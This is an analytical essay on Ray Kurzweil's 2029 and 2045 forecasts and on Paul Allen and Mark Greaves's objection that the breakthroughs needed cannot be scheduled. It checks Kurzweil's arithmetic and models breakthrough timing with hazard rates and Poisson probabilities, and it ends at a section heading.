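# Kurzweil's 2045 Singularity Date and the Objection That It Depends on Unpredictable Breakthroughs

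## Kurzweil's forecast and the objection to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that unaided humans can no longer follow the change. The best-known forecast of its date comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author whose companies developed speech-recognition software. He expects human-level AI, a system that does essentially all the cognitive work a person can do, by 2029, and the singularity in 2045. He bases both dates on trend extrapolation, extending measured growth curves, mostly for computing, into the future. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves objected to this method in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay in MIT Technology Review. They argued that human-level AI would first require scientific discoveries, and that extending a growth curve cannot predict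 when those will happen.

The idea of the Singularity is older than Kurzweil's forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" once machines design their own successors. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in a 1986 novel and a 1993 paper. Kurzweil added a general law of technological change and used it to predict when the Singularity would occur.

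### What the two dates mark

Kurzweil's 2029 date is for a machine that matches a person. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the human abilities such a machine must have include musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, moving through the physical world and responding appropriately to emotion. He estimated that hardware with the capacity of a human brain would cost about $1,000 by around 2020 and that the software to run on it would take about a decade longer, which gave him a date at the end of the 2020s.

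In *So what is the singularity?* (2005), a set of questions and answers explaining his books, Kurzweil calls human-level AI "just the precursor" to the singularity. Machines at that level would have access to their own design and would improve it in ever shorter cycles, until unenhanced people could not keep up. He expects people to merge with the machines through microscopic devices in the blood and brain, and he insists that the resulting civilization would still be human.

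Kurzweil's definitions of the singularity shift in emphasis. In the 2001 essay, it is change so fast that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In the 2005 book, it is also an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions through merger with machines. Neither definition specifies what an observer should look for in a particular year, but his numerical forecast does. He predicts that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

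Kurzweil also writes that a computer at the human level "will necessarily soar past it". On his account, superhuman AI, a system that clearly exceeds the best humans across essentially all cognitive work, should therefore appear well before 2045, and could do so in the 2030s. He dates the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI because he ties it to the total volume of machine intelligence, which he expects to take until 2045 to grow large enough.

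### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on a general claim about technology, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolutionary processes, among which he counts both biology and technology, use the methods from one stage to create the next, as engineers do when they use existing computers to design new ones. Better tools make the next stage come sooner. As a result, the output of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each equal period. Success also attracts money, and the extra resources increase the growth rate itself. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

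Exponential growth usually runs into a limit. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until food and space run short, and Kurzweil accepts that any single technology behaves in much the same way. Its growth follows an S-curve, starting slowly, then rising steeply and levelling off. He claims that a new method takes over as progress with the old one slows, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to one continuing exponential. By 2001, computing had gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. That year, he expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed them.

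So Kurzweil accounts for breakthroughs in his forecast, meaning new ideas or methods that routine refinement of existing methods does not produce. A breakthrough joins one S-curve to the next, and he relies on breakthroughs arriving in time because in computing they had done so at least four times.

Kurzweil bases his claim of acceleration on a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The vertical axis shows price-performance, measured as the amount of computation that 1,000 inflation-adjusted dollars could buy. Steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil found a line that bends upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

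He also offers a small mathematical model, which the 2005 book sets out in an appendix. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows as e^(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets the resources that society puts into computing, N, grow exponentially as well, and makes the growth of knowledge depend on both:

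N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. That is the double exponential.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is largely built into the assumption that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. The model has no term for problems that get harder as the easy ones run out, or for problems that more computing doesn't help solve. The knowledge it describes is how to build computers. Kurzweil says the formulas are similar for other kinds of knowledge, including knowledge of human intelligence, but the model has no separate variable for knowledge of that kind.

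In a broader version of the law, Kurzweil holds that the rate of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. A rate that doubles every ten years adds up to nearly 15,000 years' worth in a century, so his figure is the right order of magnitude. But a "year of progress" is a much vaguer unit than operations per second per dollar, and Kurzweil does not use it to calculate the 2045 date.

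### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

That calculation takes up barely more than two paragraphs of *The Singularity Is Near*, and the steps are simple enough to check by hand.

Kurzweil starts by estimating the computing power of the human brain, scaling up from small regions whose function researchers have reproduced in software. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's image processing needs a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that patch of neurons, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts's work on how people locate sounds implies 10¹¹ calculations per second for at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which also gives about 10¹⁴. A University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum leads to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be safe, then multiplies by ten billion people (10¹⁰)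 to get 10²⁶ calculations per second for all of humanity.

Kurzweil next estimates the supply of machine computation. He expects 1,000 dollars to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times 1,000 dollars, so one year's purchases would provide 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, the same as all human brains together. Specialized chips and the idle capacity of networked machines could raise that up to a thousandfold. He does not call this the singularity, because parity is not yet a "profound expansion" of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, though, he expects 1,000 dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's purchases would then provide 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, and dividing by humanity's 10²⁶ gives 10⁹, the factor of a billion.

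| Step | Value | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | Estimates from simulations of a few regions, rounded up |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ calculations per second | Multiplication by a round ten billion people |
| Yearly spending on computing | 10¹² dollars | Projection from a stated 10¹¹ or more in 2005 |
| Computation for 1,000 dollars, mid-2040s | 10²⁶ calculations per second | Extrapolation of the twentieth-century curve |
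| Machine computation bought in one year | 10³⁵ calculations per second | Multiplication |
| Computation counts as intelligence | One human mind for every 10¹⁶ | Assumption |

The multiplication holds up. The inputs are less tidy. Kurzweil's own appendix fits the following formula to the century of data, with S for calculations per second per 1,000 dollars:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

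The formula in the book's appendix puts one human brain for 1,000 dollars at around 2023 and all human brains at around 2049. The 2001 essay gave the same years, assuming 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a brain. It added that a brain's worth of computing would cost one cent by about 2037, and humanity's worth one cent by about 2059. The book's main text therefore places the decisive threshold about four years earlier than the appendix does. For 2045 the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations per second, and the machines bought that year would have about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, well short of a billion. The spending figures also differ. The main text gives more than 100 billion dollars a year at the time of writing, while the appendix gives about a trillion. On a curve this steep, a factor of ten moves the date by only two or three years. None of these discrepancies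 would matter to a forecast of "around the middle of the century", but they show that 2045 is a less precise date than it looks.

The rising growth rate matters far more. If price-performance had kept growing at the formula's rate for 2000, doubling about every fourteen months, 1,000 dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2026, hardly later than with acceleration. It would not buy the computing power of all human brains until the mid-2060s. Kurzweil's date for hardware that matches a single human brain therefore hardly changes without the double exponential, but his date for the singularity depends on it.

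The threshold is also partly a matter of choice, since nothing in the arithmetic makes a billion the multiple at which change becomes a rupture. The same formula would put a multiple of one million in the early 2040s, and Kurzweil's own figures would put parity in the early 2030s.

Kurzweil defends the date by pointing out how little it depends on his estimate of the brain's computation. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computation than he thinks, the singularity comes about eight years later. A factor of a million delays it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one. This is a strength of forecasts from exponential curves, in which large errors in quantity become small errors in time. But if nobody knows how to write the software, the forecaster has no factor to put into the formula, unless sheer computation can make up for the missing knowledge.

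Past price-performance can be measured, but its course up to the 2040s is extrapolated, as is the level of spending. The step from computation to intelligence rests on two assumptions. The first is that somebody will have found software that uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second at least as well as a brain does. The second is that a billion times humanity's computing capacity amounts to a billion times its intelligence, which may not hold if many human-level minds are not equivalent to one greater mind. Kurzweil acknowledges the need for software, calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". He expects to get it by reverse engineering the brain, which means scanning it, modelling its regions and copying their principles of operation. In the 2005 questions and answers, he thought it conservative to expect effective models of the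 whole brain by the mid-2020s.

### The objection

Allen and Greaves base their objection on this need for software. They accept that a singularity "might one day occur", but they think it "will be a very long time coming". They argue that the software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that original science does not advance on an exponential schedule. "Truly significant conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted," they write. They add that natural systems tend to get harder to study as research progresses, an effect they call the complexity brake. They do not rule out 2045, but in their view a singularity by then would depend on breakthroughs that nobody can foresee and could not be predicted simply by extending an exponential curve.

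Showing that breakthroughs are unpredictable does not establish that they will be late, since an event that nobody can predict might also come early. Allen and Greaves do believe that the singularity is a long way off, but showing that delay is more likely requires a further argument, such as the complexity brake. This distinction is easy to lose in summary. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), an outline of the essay by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, describes it as an argument that the singularity will not arrive by 2045.

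Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that his two critics had cited only his 2001 essay and had not dealt with the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. The complaint has some merit, since the book has a chapter on the software of human intelligence and a separate reply to "the criticism from software". The two sides are closer on hardware than the titles of their essays suggest, because neither thinks that fast computers are enough. They disagree about the knowledge needed to make a machine intelligent, which Kurzweil believes is growing exponentially along with everything else that depends on information technology.

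Kurzweil also considered the objection that discoveries are unpredictable. He agrees that nobody can forecast whether a particular project, company or technical standard will succeed. He compares this to a gas, in which the path of one molecule is essentially impossible to predict, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very reliably because many chaotic events average out. The comparison suits price-performance, because thousands of separate improvements contribute to it and one failure has little effect. Whether it suits human-level AI depends on how many discoveries are still missing and how easily one can replace another. If human-level AI requires two or three particular insights, there are few chance events to average out.

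The dispute therefore depends first on whether human-level and superhuman AI need breakthroughs, or whether larger computers and steady refinement of known methods would be enough. If breakthroughs are needed, the second question is whether anyone can forecast when a particular one will happen or how often they will occur. The third is what the answers mean for 2045. An event whose date can't be predicted can still be likely by a given year, and Kurzweil could be right about 2045 even if his curve is a poor reason to believe it.

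## The argument that breakthroughs are needed and cannot be scheduled

Allen and Greaves wrote a magazine essay and did not number their steps. AI Impacts later laid the reasoning out as a tree of claims. Slightly rearranged, the premises are these:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, so faster computers alone will not produce it.
2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.
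3. There are three routes to the software (understanding the brain, copying it, or building intelligence from scratch), and each still needs major discoveries.
4. Discovery is irregular, and major breakthroughs do not come when people predict them.
5. Understanding a natural system gets harder the further it goes, which is the complexity brake.

Allen and Greaves conclude that no one can predict the date of the singularity from a hardware curve, and that the singularity is a very long way off.

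Few people dispute the first premise. Kurzweil recalls that critics of his 1999 book were already telling him that "software is stuck in the mud" while hardware grew exponentially. A year before the Allen and Greaves essay, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made a similar argument in *The Singularity*. He wrote that the biggest bottleneck is finding the right algorithms, so hardware extrapolation is "not a good guide" to when AI will arrive. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg and Shulman, 2010) spelled out the hardware argument that other forecasters had used. In that argument, Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, produces cheap processors of human capacity by about 2040, these lead to human-level AI within 30 years, and an intelligence explosion follows. The second step allows 30 years for all the missing software research, while Kurzweil allows about ten, and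 neither number comes from the hardware curve.

### The three routes

On the first route, neuroscientists work out how the brain produces thought, and programmers use the same principles. Allen and Greaves say brain science would need "a massive acceleration" to do this on Kurzweil's timetable, and they see no sign of one. AI Impacts lists the three discoveries they cite to show how irregularly the field moves: long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that fire together), the arrangement of the cortex in columns of cells with related functions, and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself).

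The second route is to copy a brain without first understanding its principles, by scanning it and running the scan as a program. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen and Greaves's objection that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together. The third route is to build intelligence without using the brain as a model. Allen and Greaves thought AI research was far from managing this and that the complexity brake slowed it too.

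Since the routes are alternatives, Kurzweil needs only one of them to work by 2045, while Allen and Greaves need all three to fail, which is hard to establish with qualitative evidence. AI Impacts considers the claims about speed the controversial part of the argument and finds too little support in the essay to judge them. Allen and Greaves say that progress is slow and that there is far to go, but they measure neither the pace nor the distance, so even if they are right, the work could still be finished within 34 years.

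### Building a mind without understanding one

The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon objected to the second premise almost at once. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, published on 13 October 2011, he argued that people can model systems they do not understand. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was improving exponentially and that, if this continued, computers would be able to simulate a human brain sometime this century. If thinking depends on the pattern of activity in the brain and not on the material, a detailed enough copy would think, even though its makers would understand it no better than people now understand themselves.

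Cannon had made the same case that July in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, a reply to the neuroscientist David Linden. Linden held that understanding of the brain was growing linearly. Cannon accepted this but argued that slow progress in understanding the brain need not delay AI if AI is built by copying the brain.

Cannon's reply to the comparison with the bird is weaker. He agrees that a model must capture how the brain works over time as well as its structure, and he sees no reason why scanners should be limited to structure. His example is functional magnetic resonance imaging, but that tracks blood flow averaged over many thousands of neurons and over seconds, which is far from recording what individual connections do. The phrase "sufficient detail" is also unclear. Somebody has to decide whether the copy needs every protein in a synapse or only the strength of the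 connection, and then find out what is missing when the first copy fails. Both tasks require some theory, though perhaps much less than a full science of cognition. Cannon has also replaced one extrapolation with another, since his "sometime this century" comes from a trend in scanning.

Chalmers makes the point without relying on the trend. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, had argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that brute-force emulation could come first and the theory later, once scientists had an emulation to experiment on. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also reach intelligence by a path quite unlike the human one. Natural selection is the obvious precedent, since it produced human intelligence without any understanding. But it took hundreds of millions of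 years and may have depended on luck. Any being who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence about the odds. Chalmers accepts that worry and gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

The second premise is therefore too strong. A deep science of cognition would be one way to get the software, but nobody has shown that it is the only way. The argument can still use a weaker premise, that in 2011 no existing method was known to lead to human-level AI through routine refinement. The missing breakthrough might have been a theory of thought, a brain scanner or a learning algorithm, and the development of AI since then is better evidence of which was needed than any argument from 2011.

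### The complexity brake

What Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake typically occurs as scientists study a natural system more deeply. They need more specialized knowledge to describe what they find, and they have to expand their theories in increasingly complicated ways. The main example is the brain, where researchers find more variation among neurons the closer they look. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog, quotes their point that understanding the brain's structure therefore "is getting harder as we learn more".

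Kurzweil's model of growing knowledge contains no brake, but adding one is simple. Let W be knowledge of the brain, and let research effort grow as e^(gt). If every new piece of knowledge costs the same effort, W also grows exponentially, at the rate g. Now suppose that the cost of the next piece rises in proportion to W^β:

dW/dt = e^(gt) / W^β

In the long run W grows as e^(gt/(1+β)). That is still exponential growth, only slower, and with β = 1 the doubling time is twice as long. A harsher brake makes the cost rise exponentially with what scientists already know:

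dW/dt = e^(gt) / e^(bW)

W then approaches a straight line with slope g/b. Exponentially growing effort produces linear progress, the pace Linden reported for brain science. If effort also stopped growing, knowledge would increase only with the logarithm of time.

So a brake is compatible with almost any date. It could delay Kurzweil's by a few years or a few centuries, depending on its strength, which Allen and Greaves do not estimate. The delay also depends on how much there is to learn. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, Kurzweil points out that the brain "is not of infinite complexity". That is a fair reply, since even linear progress eventually completes a finite task, and a builder may not need to complete it.

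The brake is also in slight tension with the fourth premise, that discovery is irregular. A forecaster who could measure a steady brake would fit a slower curve and get a later date, but no curve gives a reliable date if discovery is truly irregular. The two premises are compatible if the brake describes the average pace of discovery and irregularity describes the scatter around it.

Later writers have treated the unpredictability of breakthroughs as a reason to expect them late. An AI researcher writing for the Indian news site Scroll.in expected computers to match humans in half a century at the earliest. Because that requires breakthroughs, which are hard to predict, the researcher added that "it might even be a century or more" and that readers need not worry. But breakthroughs that are hard to predict might also come in less than half a century.

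### Predicting what and predicting when

Two philosophers had defended the fourth premise in a more general form. Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against the belief that history follows laws that make its course predictable. He argued in the preface that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history insofar as it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought this applied equally to calculating machines and human scientists, since neither can work out its own future results in advance.

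Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). A person in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes the rim, the spokes, the hub and perhaps an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel, which leaves nothing to predict. MacIntyre limits the claim to radical innovation, in which the discovery consists of a new concept. Anyone who could predict such a discovery in full would already have the concept.

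This argument seems right about the content of ideas, but someone can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. MacIntyre's speaker could have said that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. The companion would have understood, and the two might even have had evidence for the prediction if their people had found a better method every few years for as long as anyone remembered. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI for 2029 is of the same kind. It specifies what a machine will be able to do, and he does not claim to know the machine's program, so he avoids MacIntyre's paradox.

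Predicting what an idea will contain and predicting when somebody will have it are separate problems, and it may be possible to solve only one of them. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* imagines a nuclear bomb with a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, so that everybody knows what will happen but not when. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes the less familiar reverse case, using a model in which researchers make new ideas by combining old ones. At one stage there are 210 ideas, which can be paired in 21,945 ways, so even if most pairs are worthless, the next stage will have many more ideas. The number of good ideas grows roughly exponentially for about five periods and then explodes. The model gives the number of ideas in each period but not their content. Real science may not behave this way, but it is coherent to forecast the rate of discovery without knowing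 any of the discoveries.

Popper accepted some kinds of social prediction. He allowed, for instance, that economists could predict what would follow under stated conditions. But he insisted that a trend, unlike a law, holds only as long as the conditions behind it last. A forecaster who extends a trend has to say what those conditions are.

Still, ignorance of the content makes timing harder to judge. An engineer with the plans for a bridge can estimate when it will open by counting the spans that remain, but a forecaster who does not know what the missing idea is cannot count the steps that lead to it. The forecaster has only evidence from outside the problem, such as how often comparable discoveries have come in the past, how many people are looking and how fast that number is growing. Popper's and MacIntyre's argument rules out the better kind of evidence about dates, which is knowledge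 of the remaining steps. To conclude that breakthroughs "cannot be scheduled", Allen and Greaves also need a separate, factual claim that the outside evidence is too irregular to use. What such evidence implies for the probability of a breakthrough by 2045 can then be calculated.

### Molecules and inventions

Kurzweil's case rests on outside evidence of this kind, which he thinks is very regular. When Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, Kurzweil answered in October 2011 that many scientific laws describe the combined result of a great many small events, as with a gas. He had used the gas comparison for years. In a 2007 talk, he showed a chart of transistor prices. A dollar bought one transistor in 1968, ten million in 2002 and a hundred million by the time of the talk. He said the curve looked more like the output of "some table top experiment"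 than the jagged line one would expect from the work of millions of people in thousands of companies, through wars, recessions and trade disputes. He used the gas comparison to explain why the curve was so smooth.

If a total is the sum of N independent contributions, and each varies by about as much as its own average size, the typical error in the total is about 1/√N of the total. That is 1 percent for ten thousand contributions and 58 percent for three. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so its error is below one part in a hundred billion, and no industry will ever be that regular.

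The independence of the contributions matters as much as their number. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the error never falls below about 32 percent, however many there are. Some correlation is hard to avoid, because researchers in one field read the same papers, depend on the same funders and often get stuck on the same problem. Size also matters, because when one contribution is larger than all the rest together, the total depends mostly on when that one comes.

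Kurzweil's comparison fits if human-level AI is like price-performance. Each improvement multiplies price-performance by some factor, so if one fails, the figure is only slightly lower that year. But human-level AI may instead need several parts at once, in which case it has to wait for the slowest one. A reader commenting on a blog post by Robin Hanson, an economist who studies innovation, gave the first nuclear bomb as an example of such a goal. Many improvements went into the bomb, but its yield stayed at zero until the last was in place, then jumped to 22 kilotons. If human-level AI is similar, steady progress on the parts is little help in predicting when it will arrive.

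In an essay for Edge, an online science magazine, Kurzweil also argues that breakthroughs will come on time because the pressure to find a new method increases as the limits of the old one come into view. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep the vacuum, transistors took over. When he wrote, dozens of projects were already working on successors to the flat chip. This explains well how an industry avoids depending on a single discovery, since only one of the dozens of candidates has to work. But pressure cannot guarantee a result. Allen and Greaves's examples of irregular progress include nuclear fusion and cancer research, two fields in which people have badly wanted an answer.

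### How lumpy innovation is

Whether inventions resemble molecules is partly an empirical question, and Hanson has written about it for years. He calls progress lumpy when it arrives in a few large packages and smooth when it arrives in many small ones. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson (2022) holds that innovation is quite smooth on the largest scales. It consists mostly of small, relatively independent lumps, and even the rare big ones barely move the overall curve. For AI, Hanson proposes a test using citations, since a bigger advance should collect more of them. Researchers had found that citations in most disciplines follow the same curve once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal, and Hanson expected that they would not be.

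Citations are a doubtful measure of the size of an advance. The main difficulty, which Hanson himself mentions, is that they may reflect a paper's rank within its field instead. The most important paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was a slight improvement or a revolution. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but citation data alone cannot rule it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, takes the opposite view. He argues that a single abstract insight can make a very large set of problems solvable at once, as calculus did. He and Hanson debated this on the blog they then shared, and they and their colleagues later collected the exchange as a book. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's summary of the scenario he is arguing against, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation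 in the architecture of AI software and its system quickly pulls ahead of everyone else's.

Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence. DeepMind's program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, discarded everything humans had worked out about the game, and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending", and Hanson suggested the citation test. Hanson is right on the narrow point, since a single case is weak evidence about a distribution. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most cognitive work lacks.

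AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds human evolution weak evidence, as the argument stands, that progress comes in large jumps. The argument is that people are closely related to apes but vastly more successful, which suggests that a small change in the brain can have an enormous effect. But nobody has settled whether individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of ability, or whether people owe their success to a new capacity for sharing what each of them learns.

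Hanson's own account of history is less smooth than his account of invention. Hanson separates innovation from what he calls meta-innovation, an improvement in the process by which people or organisms try new things and spread the good ones. This has come in four huge lumps:

| Lump | Doubling time afterwards | What doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | About 30 million years | Largest brain size on Earth |
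| Human culture | About 250,000 years | Population |
| Farming | About 1,000 years | Population |
| Industry | About 15 years | Economic output |

Each later lump made growth 60 to 240 times faster and took less time than one doubling at the old pace. Based on this pattern, Hanson expects another lump within roughly 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. He says it "boggles the mind" to imagine what the innovation might be. So he dates a discovery without knowing what it will be, which the argument from Popper and MacIntyre might seem to rule out. His date is also very imprecise, as one would expect from four cases measured in three different units.

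This history both supports and weakens Kurzweil's case. If progress towards human-level AI is ordinary innovation, the gas comparison has some merit. But his singularity would change the process of innovation itself, since machines would be designing their successors, and on Hanson's account changes of that kind are few and large. Steady progress can also be slow. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several, partly because he expected steady progress to give plenty of warning.

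### How much of the case needs a trend

Chalmers argues for superhuman AI with hardly any extrapolation. He starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, and argues that people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning to simulate its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. The emulation will be a human-level AI. He says this will happen "before long, absent defeaters", by which he means within centuries, unless something like a disaster or a decision not to proceed prevents it. He gives human-level AI a better than even chance before 2100, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, so his estimate is well after Kurzweil's date of 2029.

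The second step, that people will gain the capacity to emulate a brain, still relies on continued progress. But Chalmers needs only that understanding keeps growing and meets no fixed barrier, not that it grows at a particular rate. His long horizon also allows for the complexity brake. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of philosophy and science, had suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers allows the rest of this century for simulating single cells and their connections, another century for whatever matters inside the neurons and in the overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". His argument loses precision by allowing for a delay of a century or two, so it can't be used to judge the 2045 date.

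Chalmers's argument for the step from human-level to superhuman AI also does not depend on a curve. It relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces at least an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. If that holds, each generation improves on the last by at least some fixed amount. If the gains shrink, progress can stall. When each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never reaches twice the first improvement. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection. Chalmers answers that his premises rule out shrinking gains, but concedes that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on whether the thesis is true. A teacher in one of his audiences remarked that the same reasoning might apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a possible parody of the argument,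 in which a "superteacher" trains still better teachers and a teaching explosion follows. Nobody expects that to happen, which suggests that the thesis needs evidence for each field it covers.

Kurzweil needs the exponential trend to justify his dates. The biologist PZ Myers made this point a year before Allen and Greaves. Kurzweil had complained that he predicted a reverse-engineered brain within two decades, not one. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the timescale made no difference, because exponential growth was the only reason Kurzweil had given for any date.

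Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045) depend on breakthroughs in somewhat different ways. Sandberg and Shulman argue that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. When software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper in the meantime, so the program can run on many fast machines as soon as it is found. If Kurzweil's formula held until 2045 and the software were found only that year, the computers sold that year would have about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains. Most of the sixteen years he puts between human-level AI and the singularity would then disappear. A breakthrough that came ten years late would therefore make the 2029 forecast wrong but might leave the 2045 date nearly intact, provided that the hardware curve held and that computing capacity turns into intelligence as he assumes.

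## What unpredictable breakthroughs imply about a date

Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but we can calculate how likely it is to decay by a given date. An atom of iodine-131 has an even chance of decaying within eight days, while an atom of uranium-238 needs about 4.5 billion years for the same chance. They differ in their hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Allen and Greaves may be right that breakthroughs don't follow a schedule, but that implies nothing about 2045 without an estimate of the hazard rate for those breakthroughs.

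If the hazard rate is a constant λ per year, the chance that the event happens within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With λ = 0.1, or one event every ten years on average, the chance is about 50 percent within seven years, 63 percent within ten and 95 percent within thirty. Most waits are shorter than the average because a few very long ones raise the average. With a constant rate, the expected remaining wait also doesn't depend on how long someone has already waited, so a person who knows the rate and has waited twenty years without the event happening should still expect to wait ten more.

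### How many breakthroughs, and how fast

Human-level AI may need several breakthroughs. In the simplest model, a Poisson process, they arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. If m is the number expected in a period, the chance that at least k arrive is

P = 1 − Σ e^(−m) mⁿ / n!, summed from n = 0 to k − 1

Each term in the sum is the chance of exactly n breakthroughs, so the formula subtracts every outcome with too few.

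Suppose, for illustration, that relevant breakthroughs come once every ten years on average. No data support that figure. The expected number in the 34 years from 2011 to 2045 is then m = 3.4. The chance of no breakthrough is 3 percent, of exactly one 11 percent and of exactly two 19 percent. If human-level AI needs three, the chance of having them by 2045 is the remaining probability, about 66 percent.

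| Breakthroughs needed | 2011 to 2045, steady rate | 2011 to 2045, rate growing 5% a year | 2026 to 2045, steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | over 99% | 85% |
| 2 | 85% | over 99% | 57% |
| 3 | 66% | 99% | 30% |
| 5 | 26% | 94% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 41% | under 0.01% |

The last column restarts the clock in 2026, with m = 1.9, and counts only breakthroughs still missing at that point.

At the same steady rate, the missing breakthroughs are more likely than not to arrive by 2045 if there were three in 2011, but very unlikely to if there were ten. Even if only three were missing, the chance of having them all by the earlier date of 2029 is 27 percent.

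Needing more breakthroughs also makes the date more predictable relative to the length of the wait, because chance events average out, as in Kurzweil's gas analogy. At an average of one breakthrough per decade, the wait for one averages ten years, with a typical error of ten years, while the wait for ten averages a century, with a typical error of about 32 years. In this model, a critic who believes that many discoveries are missing has good reason to expect a late date but less reason to say that nobody can forecast it.

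The growing rate makes an even larger difference. If the rate starts at λ and grows continuously at g a year, the expected number of breakthroughs is m = λ(e^(gt) − 1)/g. With 5 percent growth, m rises from 3.4 to about 8.9, and the chance of at least ten breakthroughs rises from 0.3 percent to 41 percent. By 2045 a breakthrough would be arriving about every twenty-two months. The most obvious source of that growth is more people and money in research, but a forecaster can only project those by extending a trend, which is Kurzweil's method applied to research effort.

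A strong enough complexity brake would cancel the gain from more effort, while AI systems that help with research might increase it. The example assumes 5 percent growth in breakthroughs, which is a stronger assumption than 5 percent growth in the number of researchers.

### A forecast without a capability curve

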